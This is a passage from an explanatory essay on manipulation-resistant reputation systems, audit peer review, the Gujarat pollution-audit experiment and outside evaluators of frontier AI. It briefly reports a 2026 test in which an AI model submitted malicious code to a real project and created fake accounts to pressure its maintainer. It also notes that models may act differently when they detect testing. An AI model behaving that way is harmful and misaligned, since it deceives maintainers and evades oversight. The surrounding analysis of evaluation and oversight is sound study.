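B = 0.15/N + 0.85 × A

Substituting one equation into the other gives A = x/0.2775 + 1/N, or about 3.6x + 1/N. If B didn't link back, A would score only x + 0.15/N. With the return link, a reader at A comes back after each visit with probability 0.85 × 0.85, and so visits A 3.6 times on average before jumping away. If x is twice the average score, the return link raises A from 2.15 times the average to 8.2 times. B scores 7.1 times the average, although no outside page links to it.

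A ring of twenty raises its members' scores as much as a ring of two. If every member receives x from outside and links only to the next member, each scores about 6.7x + 1/N, whatever the ring's size. The formula also gives the same boost to two honest specialists who cite only each other.

Fake pages make things worse, because the reader's random jumps land on them too. With a million real pages on the web, 10,000 fake pages that exchange links with A would raise A's score to about 4,600 times the average, even if no real page linked to it. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) gives an example with three pages. When one page drops its outgoing link and exchanges links with a single fake page, its score rises from 0.21 to 0.41.

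### What trusted seeds stop

EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, changes the random jumps so that each one lands on a trusted seed, a party the operators chose because they believe it is reliable. Trust then spreads from the seeds through vouches.

EigenTrust also limits how much trust each party can give out. If Ann had six more good downloads than bad ones from Ben and two more from Carla, she gives Ben three-quarters of her trust and Carla a quarter. Praising Ben more would raise his share only by lowering Carla's.

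With seeds, a ring that no outsider vouches for scores zero. The terms with N disappear from the equations above, leaving A = 0.85 × B and B = 0.85 × A, which hold only if both scores are zero. Adding accounts to the ring doesn't change this.

The protection ends as soon as one outsider vouches for a member. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, analysed a version of PageRank in which every jump returns to a single trusted party. They proved that the best manipulation is to drop all vouches for others and exchange vouches with one fake account. By the arithmetic above, that still turns a real vouch worth x into 3.6x, and further fakes add nothing. A ring of real experts, who all have some outside support, doesn't need any fake accounts.

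Liu and colleagues address this by scoring the chance that the reader reaches a party before jumping away, instead of the time the reader spends there. Return visits to A then add nothing to its score, so A gains nothing from its own outgoing vouches. B's vouch for A still counts, because some readers reach A through B, but only as much as if A had never vouched for B. In simulations with agents who cheated in this way, the method distinguished good parties from bad ones better than PageRank did. It still gives parties a slight reason to withhold honest praise, because a vouch for a rival can raise the rival's score.

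### Why treating everyone alike fails

A useful scoring rule must favour particular parties in some way to resist fake identities. In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule can resist them, apart from trivial rules that give everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of vouches and not on who the parties are. Star counts, citation counts and standard PageRank are all symmetric.

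Tang sketches the proof, which works by copying the network. Suppose Mallory ranks below Ann. Mallory creates a fake copy of every other party. The copies vouch for one another and for Mallory exactly as the originals do, and Mallory vouches for the copies as she does for the originals. The enlarged network is a mirror image with Mallory in the middle, so the fake Ann's position is identical to Ann's, and a symmetric rule must give them the same score. Mallory now controls an account that ranks as high as Ann.

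Few attackers could copy a whole network, but they may not need to. According to Loiseau's (2016) lecture slides, *Network Economics*, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one fake identity. The theorem assumes that identities are free, so it can be avoided by checking passports or charging for accounts, which makes fakes harder or more expensive to create. Choosing seeds also avoids it, by breaking the symmetry between the original network and its copy, because copying a seed does not make the copy a seed.

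### Measuring trust as a flow

Some asymmetric rules resist fakes. In one family, each vouch works like a pipe with a limited capacity, and Ann's score for Ben is the most that could flow from her to him through all the pipes combined. Suppose honest parties have given Mallory vouches with a total capacity of 2. Mallory can create a thousand fakes and connect them with enormous pipes, but everything that reaches them still has to pass through the pipes from the honest parties, so neither Mallory nor any of the fakes can score more than 2.

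The limit applies to each account separately, so a thousand fakes may each have a modest score and together obtain a great deal (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*). Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999, avoided this by dividing a single flow among all its members, which limits how many malicious accounts can get in (Prost, 2026, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*). Each accepted account uses up one unit of the flow and passes on the rest. If a careless member has five units and vouches only for Mallory, at most four accounts on Mallory's side can get in, however many there are.

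Flow-based scoring does not stop real people from pooling their support. Suppose five experts each have outside vouches worth 2 and vouch heavily for each other. The flow that reaches any of them can continue to the others, so each could score up to 10. The table compares this with the other rules. In it, x is the score a party would have without any arrangement, and the small terms involving N are left out.

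| Scoring rule | One party with one fake account | Two real parties who vouch only for each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PageRank | 3.6x, and more with more fakes | 6.7x each |
| PageRank with trusted seeds | 3.6x, however many fakes | 6.7x each |
| Chance of being reached from a seed | x | about 1.85x each |
| Largest flow from a trusted party | x, and up to x for each fake | up to 2x each |
| Shortest chain from a trusted party | x | x each, if both are equally close |

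The shortest-chain rule ranks people by how few vouches separate them from the trusted party. Tang calls it the rule most resistant to manipulation, but it is also the least informative because it uses only the shortest chain. Someone with one careless vouch from a friend of the trusted party ranks the same as someone with fifty vouches from such friends. Across all these methods, Tang found that the more of the network a rule uses, the more ways there are to manipulate it.

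A party can also manipulate a flow rule by withholding a vouch. In Tang's example, one party drops its vouch for a better-placed rival, whose score falls from 2 to 1, leaving the two tied. Stannat and colleagues describe the flow rule as safe against manipulation of rank as well as score, but Tang's example contradicts this, and Loiseau agrees with Tang in a set of slides.

### The choice of seeds decides who counts

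When a reputation system starts from trusted seeds, its scores depend on who is chosen as a seed as well as on the vouches. Suppose two research communities are equally large and equally good, and members of each give 95% of their vouches to their own side and 5% to the other. If all the seeds belong to one community, EigenTrust's formula with a damping factor of 0.85 gives the other community only 18% of all trust. Moving a fifth of the seeds to the other community raises its share to 31%, and only an even split brings it to 50%. This gap comes from benign affinity, without wrongdoing by either community.

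The system gives no trust to an honest newcomer if nobody connected to a seed has vouched for them, just as it gives none to an isolated ring of colluders. This false positive is a result of the system's design, and it most affects people from small fields, new institutions and countries with few ties to the seeds.

A dishonest seed is worse, because if one of ten seeds vouches only for members of a ring, and they vouch only for each other and the seed, the seed and the ring together hold at least 10% of all trust in the network. Tang finds reliance on seeds unsatisfying, since it is unclear where they come from and how anyone can guarantee that none is malicious.

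Seeds can still work very well against mass-produced accounts. SybilRank, a related method, spreads trust from seeds along friendships for a few steps. When Tuenti, a Spanish social network, tried it, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected under its existing system of user reports. But SybilRank relies on there being few links between real users and fakes, and a ring of established experts has many links to honest colleagues. Prost also cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network, where honest users have few links, defeat methods of this type.

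### Learning from results instead of vouches

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, describes a protocol that needs no seeds because it relies on how people's dealings turn out. In each round, two users from a community meet and decide whether to deal with each other. Each learns only their own gain or loss, which can be at most ρ. The results are noisy, so a bad result may be bad luck.

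The protocol works as follows:

1. A central program keeps a number for every pair of users, which is the probability that it will let them deal with each other. All the numbers start at 1.
2. After each deal, the users report their results, and a learning algorithm estimates which pairs it should separate and which it should bring together.
3. The program adjusts the numbers slightly. If a pair's number is 0.8, a "cut" signal of 0.1 lowers it to 0.72, and a "join" signal of 0.1 raises it to 0.82.
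4. If one side gained more than the other, a digital currency records the debt. The program gives less weight to the results of users who run up large debts.

The learning algorithm generalises from one pair of users to others, so two strangers can benefit from the experience of people they have never met. Christiano proved that any group of honest users does nearly as well as if its members had known each other from the start and dealt with nobody else. This holds for every such group at once, so communities with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

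Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user adds a loss on the order of ρ × k^(2/3) to the honest users' total. Ignoring a constant factor left unspecified in the proof, that is 100ρ over 1,000 interactions and 10,000ρ over a million, so the loss per interaction falls from 0.1ρ to 0.01ρ. No protocol can reduce the loss below the order of ρ × √k, or about 32ρ over 1,000 interactions, because honest users have to suffer some losses before they can tell who is causing them.

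Christiano calls the protocol far from practical. With plausible figures, it would need tens of thousands of interactions per user, though a tighter analysis might reduce that to hundreds. It also assumes that honest users report their results truthfully, although each would gain in the short run by understating them. The limit on harm applies to each dishonest user, so someone who creates a thousand fake accounts can do a thousand times as much harm. Christiano suggests newcomers could pay a deposit of at least ρ before each deal with an established user and get it back if the deal goes well.

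Expert endorsement offers far fewer chances to learn. A regulator might rely on the same expert ten times, and under the formula, the loss over ten interactions can reach 4.6ρ, nearly half of the worst possible. The regulator may also wait years to find out whether the advice was good, or never find out.

### Vouching as an entry requirement

Some working systems check only whether anyone suitable has vouched for a newcomer. arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before peer review, requires people submitting to a subject area for the first time to be endorsed. For years, many newcomers were endorsed automatically because they had an email address at a recognised institution. In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting the address alone. A newcomer now needs either an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper in the field, or a personal endorsement from an established author in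 that field.

In effect, arXiv's past authors are its seeds. One endorsement is enough, so one willing endorser can let in any number of people unless arXiv notices. The 2026 rule makes personal endorsements more necessary, and so more valuable to anyone who might trade or sell them. arXiv's moderators still screen the papers, so a bad endorsement lets someone submit a paper but doesn't guarantee that it will appear.

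Open-source maintainers have adopted similar gates. With Hashimoto's tool Vouch, a project lists the people it accepts and can also list people it has denounced. A project can read other projects' lists too, so known contributors don't have to prove themselves again, but one careless project can admit people to several. Tangled, a code-hosting site, also introduced vouching in 2026.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what arXiv's change or either tool achieved. A useful study would count both the worthless submissions kept out and the good newcomers who gave up, because a system that rejected everyone would keep out every worthless submission.

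Two cases show the kinds of attack such gates must stop. In the XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, apparently fake personas pressed the maintainer of a widely used compression program to share control with a contributor who later hid a backdoor in it. In a July 2026 test, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer. A vouching gate could have shut out the fake accounts in both cases, but it would probably have admitted the XZ contributor, who had first spent about two years doing useful work.

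### Making endorsers answer for their endorsements

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose RepuLink, a system that, unlike the scoring rules so far, penalises people who vouch for someone bad. It combines a network of endorsements and a network of feedback from actual dealings into a single reputation. A newcomer starts with a reputation proportional to that of their endorsers. If the newcomer later gets bad feedback, the endorsers lose reputation, and the people who endorsed those endorsers also lose some, to a lesser degree.

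Suppose Ben's bad feedback adds up to 10 points. RepuLink converts this into a penalty signal between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − e^(−β × 10). With β at 0.1, the signal is 0.63. Ann has given half of her endorsement weight to Ben, and each step back along the chain multiplies the penalty by a discount, here 0.5. Ann's penalty is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.16. Dana, who has endorsed only Ann, gets half of that. If Ben has had no good feedback, RepuLink also cuts Ann's endorsement of him to 37% of its strength.

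A ring's structure now increases its members' penalties. If Ann and Ben endorse only each other, Ben's bad feedback goes round the loop as the reader does in PageRank. Ann's penalty is 0.42, compared with 0.32 if Ben had endorsed nobody, and Ben gets an additional penalty of 0.21 for endorsing Ann.

But RepuLink rewards endorsers for good feedback in the same way, so the loop multiplies rewards too. The formulas for both signals add up the feedback a party has received, regardless of the reputation of whoever gave it. With the formulas as they stand, fake accounts could praise Ben to reward Ann, or complain about a rival to punish everyone who had endorsed that rival. This treats all identities alike, which is the weakness that Cheng and Friedman identified.

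In tests on real-world datasets, RepuLink did better than five other methods on four measures. Such tests can measure how accurately it ranks people, but not whether people would vouch more carefully under it, because the people in a recorded dataset never faced its penalties. Heavy penalties could also make honest people stop vouching. If an endorser loses ten points when a newcomer fails and gains one when a newcomer succeeds, endorsing raises the endorser's expected score only when the chance of success is above about 91%, so a newcomer with an 80% chance would find no endorser.

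MagMell, Prost's design for scientific publishing, also has people stake some of their own reputation when they assess a paper or vouch for a newcomer. The system destroys any reputation they lose instead of giving it to someone else. It also computes several separate signals of merit and ranks each account by its lowest one. If an account's signals are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a ring that raises the 0.9 to 1.0 increases the average but leaves the minimum at 0.3.

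In Prost's simulations, collusion rings and networks of fake identities lost rank under this rule once they went beyond a small scale. The rule also made honest accounts' ranks match their quality less closely, which is to be expected when one weak signal can sharply lower a good researcher's rank. Criticism seldom led to any outcome, because the evidence needed to settle it was rarely available. MagMell exists only as a specification, and all the data were synthetic.

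### Reputation for AI agents

Developers are now designing reputation systems for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to do tasks such as booking travel or making payments. Customers, or their own agents, may have to decide whether to trust an agent they have never dealt with. Proposals include registries of agents and public records of their past transactions. Some people call the general idea "Know Your Agent", after banks' "Know Your Customer" identity checks.

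Hu and colleagues argue that these plans copy human reputation without the conditions that make it work. They list eight, among them that the rated party persists over time, that its past behavior predicts its future behavior, that it finds a bad reputation costly and that it can't cheaply start again under a new name. They give four reasons why agents fall short:

- An agent is an assembly of parts, including a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them while keeping the name.
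- A new prompt can change how it behaves.
- It doesn't learn from a bad rating unless somebody stores the rating where it will read it.
- Anyone can copy it or discard it at almost no cost.

A high score may therefore describe a system that no longer exists. Hu and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary biology that cooperation based on reputation can last only if the chance of knowing the other party's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, that chance must exceed 25%. Suppose records exist for 60% of agents, but only a third of those records describe the agent as it now runs. The effective chance is then 20%, which is below the threshold, so cooperation breaks down.

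RepuLink depends on the same assumption. It keeps the records of parties who leave so that they can't return under a new name without their history, but this works only if the system recognises them when they come back. Agents might supply the thousands of interactions that Christiano's protocol needs, since they work quickly and can deal with many partners. A cryptographic key could prove that the same account had returned, but not that the same model was using it.

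The argument is strongest against scores attached to the agent itself. Scores could instead attach to the company that runs the agent, which persists, can lose customers and can be sued. Software firms already have reputations that survive many product changes. A score could also apply to one exact configuration and lapse whenever the operator changed it, though each update would then start with no record. Neither arrangement would stop one operator's agents from vouching for each other, so the rating system would need to know which agents share an operator.

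Hu and colleagues would rely less on ratings given after the fact and more on real-time monitoring and limits that apply while the agent is working. For example, a limit on how much an agent can spend without approval protects a customer even if all the agent's endorsements came from copies of itself. The limit wouldn't help the customer choose between two agents that both stay within it.

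## Auditors who checked each other and auditors paid by those they checked

Someone who can't judge an AI agent, or the company behind it, might rely on a professional auditor, but somebody has to judge the auditor too. In the United States, accounting firms judged each other for about 25 years. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, until an experiment stopped some factories from choosing their own auditors.

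### How accounting firms reviewed each other

An accounting firm that audits a company vouches for the company's accounts. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body, started a programme in which firms also vouched for each other's auditing. Löhlein's survey of 47 studies, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (2016), recounts that the programme was voluntary at first. The AICPA's members made it compulsory in 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, threatened to start government inspections.

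Each firm had a review every three years and normally paid for it. The firm could ask the AICPA to choose the reviewers, use a team from an association of accounting firms, or pick another firm itself. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. The firm had picked another firm in 914 of them, and the AICPA had chosen the team in only 14.

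The AICPA worried about collusion and banned reciprocal reviews, so if Firm A reviewed Firm B, Firm B couldn't review Firm A. Hilary and Lennox found no breach of this rule. Like AAAI's ban on two-cycles, it still allowed three firms to review each other in a circle.

Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files to judge whether the firm's quality controls were sound, but they didn't repeat the audits. The AICPA published their opinion, which took one of four forms.

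| Opinion | Weaknesses the reviewers found | Firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None that was significant | 453 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious | 507 |
| Modified | Serious | 34 |
| Adverse | Very serious | 7 |

Only 4% of firms received a modified or adverse opinion. In 2002 the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the programme, reported that many people summed it up as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". Deloitte had added to that suspicion in December 2001 by giving a favourable opinion on Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. This doesn't prove that Deloitte did Andersen a favour, since reviewers who sample files can miss a bad audit. Even so, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect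 firms that audit public companies.

### Evidence that the reviews were informative

Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients acted on the opinions. They divided each firm's net change in public-company clients in the year after its review by one plus the number it had before, adding the one because about a third of the firms had no such clients. The average change was +3.5% after a clean opinion, −0.3% after an unmodified opinion with weaknesses and −6.8% after a modified or adverse one. Of the 41 firms with modified or adverse opinions, 12 lost clients on balance and two gained them.

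Hilary and Lennox found evidence that clients were reacting to the opinions, rather than leaving firms whose work they already knew was poor. The opinions had no link to client changes in the year before publication. Clients also responded to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, but not to those they could have seen.

The opinions also matched some evidence of audit quality. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients whom the SEC had disciplined for misleading accounts, though the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) avoided that problem by using records from a company that insured audit firms. Firms with more weaknesses in their reviews faced more malpractice claims. Unfavourable opinions were also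 more common at firms with overworked staff and riskier clients.

The evidence is mixed. Gunny and Zhang, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that the quality of clients' reported earnings was significantly linked to the accounting violations in PCAOB reports but not to peer reviews. Löhlein cites one study that found reviewed firms' clients followed accounting rules better and another that found they didn't.

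A lenient review system can still be informative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are weak, and reviewers give a bad opinion to 15% of the weak firms and 1% of the sound ones. They would give 38 bad opinions, close to the rate in the real data, and 30 of those (79%) would go to weak firms. But 170 weak firms would pass, so a pass would lower the chance that a firm is weak only from 20% to about 18%. The actual reviewers also listed weaknesses, which made a pass more useful. When Hilary and Lennox left out the 41 firms with bad opinions, firms whose reviews listed more weaknesses still lost clients.

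### Choosing a lenient reviewer

In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) examined 907 cases in which an audit firm had two consecutive peer reviews. Firms changed reviewers after 18 of 26 modified or adverse opinions (69%), compared with 283 of 881 better opinions (32%). Lennox and Pittman conclude that firms were shopping for good opinions, as companies sometimes do with their own auditors.

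The evidence that shopping worked is weaker. Lennox and Pittman estimated that firms would have received worse opinions if they had made the opposite choice about switching reviewers, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. A firm might also change reviewers because they had fallen out. Even so, a reviewer who expects to lose the next job after criticising a client has a reason to hold back.

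Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared peer reviews of a group of firms with the PCAOB's later reports on them. The peer reviews tended to be more favourable than the PCAOB reports when firms had chosen their own reviewers or when the reviewers probably knew the firms through earlier dealings. This was less likely when the reviewers knew the firms' industry.

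Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave significantly worse opinions to firms they competed with, counting two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within 50 miles of each other. They worried that clients would mistake a mild opinion from a distant firm for a sign of quality. Anantharaman found that local reviewers were harsher than the PCAOB later was, and suggested that they understood the firm's work better. But a local rival also gains from marking a competitor down, as some conference reviewers do, and the opinion alone doesn't show whether it came from expertise or rivalry.

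Audit firms that reviewed others received better opinions themselves. Good firms may have attracted more reviewing work, but reviewers may also have been lenient with fellow reviewers.

Audit firms could sometimes get a lenient review without the reviewer's cooperation. In a survey that Löhlein describes, almost half of the firms said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over. About a fifth had been able to choose which audit the reviewer would examine, and most of those chose one that was unlikely to cause trouble.

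### What changed under public inspection

The PCAOB is funded by fees on public companies and chooses its own inspectors, who no longer work for accounting firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and others every three years. Firms can no longer choose their own reviewers, but some critics doubted that the PCAOB's inspectors knew as much about current practice as working partners.

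The PCAOB nevertheless used the old reviews. Lennox and Pittman found that 12% of the peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion from their reviewers. The share was 3% in 2005 and zero in the next two years, so the inspectors started with the firms that other auditors had criticised. The inspectors also found more weaknesses at those firms. This supports the peer reviewers' judgement, but the inspectors knew of the earlier criticism and may have looked harder.

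Lennox and Pittman then repeated the test of client behaviour on 545 PCAOB reports and 1,982 peer reviews, including the 1,001 that Hilary and Lennox had used. The table shows the share of firms with a net gain or loss of clients in the following year.

| Report | Number | Gained clients | Lost clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review: clean | 1,018 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Peer review: unmodified, with weaknesses | 900 | 18.1% | 15.1% |
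| Peer review: modified or adverse | 64 | 6.2% | 26.6% |
| PCAOB: no weaknesses | 248 | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| PCAOB: one weakness | 148 | 20.3% | 12.2% |
| PCAOB: several weaknesses | 149 | 32.2% | 34.2% |

Clients reacted to the peer reviews but showed no clear reaction to the PCAOB's reports. Firms with several weaknesses in a PCAOB report were more likely than others both to gain and to lose clients, probably because many of them were large. Inspectors sampled more audits at large firms and so found more weaknesses there. Firms with one public client averaged 0.5 weaknesses, and firms with at least 100 averaged 10.5. The difference in client growth between firms with no weaknesses and firms with several was just short of statistically significant, so the reports may have had an effect that the study was too small to detect.

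Lennox and Pittman blame the format of the PCAOB's reports. A report lists faults in particular audits but gives no overall grade. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year. In the peer reviews, clients had responded mainly to the overall verdict and to weaknesses in quality control, both of which the PCAOB left out. Public inspectors were thus more independent than peer reviewers, but clients learned less about what they found.

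Peer review became less useful. From 2004 reviewers no longer examined audits of public companies, and clients' response to a modified or adverse opinion shrank by about 80%. Firms could also leave the programme. Among 981 firms, those with a modified or adverse opinion had odds of leaving about six times those of the rest, after allowing for differences such as size.

Firms also responded differently to peer reviewers and PCAOB inspectors. Hilary and Lennox read the letters that firms sent to the AICPA after their peer reviews and found none that disputed the findings, which they took as a sign that the weaknesses were real. When the PCAOB reported weaknesses, 86 firms disagreed in writing. The inspectors may have made more mistakes, or the peer reviewers may have published only the criticisms that a paying firm would accept.

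The two sets of findings are consistent if peer reviewers mostly ranked firms correctly but rated them too favorably. Hilary and Lennox tested whether better firms received better opinions, which can be true even if every opinion is too favorable. Anantharaman found that some firms received more favorable opinions than an independent inspector would have given.

### Auditors hired by polluting factories

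Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants likely to pollute heavily to send an annual audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reporting.

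*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the Board ran an experiment on 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

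1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites without warning, typically within about ten days, and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In 2010 the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

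Re-checking a fifth of sites is enough to put every auditor at risk. An auditor with 15 plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-check, would have only about a 3.5% chance of avoiding re-checks altogether.

### False readings under the old system

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants still under the old system, without telling the plants' auditors. The legal limit for dust and soot in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at these plants reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings.

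Accurate readings can also cluster just below a limit, because plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or officials may have set a limit that most plants could just meet. Either would have produced the same cluster in the colleges' readings, which had none. An auditor who invents a reading slightly below the limit makes the plant appear to comply without making it look unusually clean.

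Across all the pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal and the colleges reported about 56%, so auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Duflo and colleagues picked many of the old-system plants for this comparison because the plants' auditors also worked under the new system, so the figure may not be exact for every auditor in the state.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors kept understating pollution. The auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

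Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked under both systems at once. In the reports filed over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. A difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre on one common measure of organic waste in water, which has a legal limit of 30.

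Most of the reduction came from water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit after cutting their pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% of the time for a plant just over the limit.

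The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants under the old system with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were real because those plants had a history of violations.

They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

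### Which parts of the package can be separated

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and re-checks as a single package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each alone, and they expected some parts to fail without the others. If the plant chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant.

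The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from the effects of the other three changes because the bonus began a year later. Reported pollution at the new-system plants had been falling through 2009. It jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began, and there was no such jump at the other plants. But the bonus applied to all the new-system plants from the same date, so attributing the jump to it assumes that nothing else changed for them then.

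There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks improved accuracy. When the colleges began taking readings at old-system plants, auditors who had recently been re-checked there reported more accurately afterwards. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the extra money would have helped an auditor who worked under both systems to do better work in both.

### Peers and dependants

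The American reviewers were peers of the firms they judged, so a firm could in principle repay a good review with one of its own. The rule against reciprocal reviews blocked direct trades of this kind, and firms seem to have obeyed it. But firms still replaced critical reviewers, and reviewers with prior connections gave kinder opinions. At least some of the leniency therefore probably came from letting firms choose their reviewers, which a ban on reciprocal reviews doesn't address.

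In Gujarat, the plant paid the auditor, so a search for reciprocity would have found nothing, as with bought reviews. The evidence came from an unusually low price, readings that clustered below a limit, and a second measurement. The second measurement was possible because pollution is a physical quantity that another team can measure again within days. Learning whether an accounting firm's quality controls are sound may take years, which is one reason researchers who studied peer review had to rely on clients' behaviour, insurance claims and later inspections.

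The Sarbanes-Oxley remedy changed who checked the auditors but left companies choosing and paying them, whereas the Gujarat remedy kept the same auditors and changed who chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues knew of no other audit market that had made that change. They caution that yearly random assignment could work badly in financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest longer assignments there.

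### Whether the reforms lasted

The United States has kept public inspection of auditors, and other countries later introduced public oversight too. Firms that audit private companies still undergo peer review, which means many firms now face both.

In Gujarat, the Board approved changes to its audit rules in 2012. A revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, paid for part of the experiment. It reports that India's National Clean Air Programme encouraged other states to adopt the Gujarat scheme, but doesn't name any that had done so. It also reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in its guidance on independent verification.

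The Board's adoption of the rules doesn't show that auditors are now reporting honestly. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the results could weaken if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. 3ie's account of the 2015 scheme doesn't mention the accuracy bonus. If the Board dropped it, auditors under the permanent scheme have less reason to be accurate than those in the experiment had in 2010.

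## Outside evaluators of frontier AI

AI developers choose their own outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. Some of the best-known evaluators take no money from developers, so they lack the financial motive that biased the factories' audits. But they still need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which only the developer can give. A developer could renew that access after a mild report or end it after a harsh one.

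### Who evaluates frontier AI

Independent research groups do much of the published work on frontier AI, the most capable current models. One of them, the nonprofit METR, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete and reviews developers' own risk reports. In 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if its model Claude Opus 4.6 automated research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differ.

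In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies hid nothing important to its conclusions, but readers cannot verify this themselves.

Apollo Research tests whether models try to undermine the people who oversee them. The company Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Britain's AI Security Institute and a smaller centre in the US Commerce Department test models for their governments.

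Commercial firms, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, also sell assessments. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which ran the accountants' peer reviews, now has a joint offering with the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

### Working inside the developers

Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a model may do harm inside the company long before release. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

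In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can harm readers as much as a redaction if the model is already on sale when the finding appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

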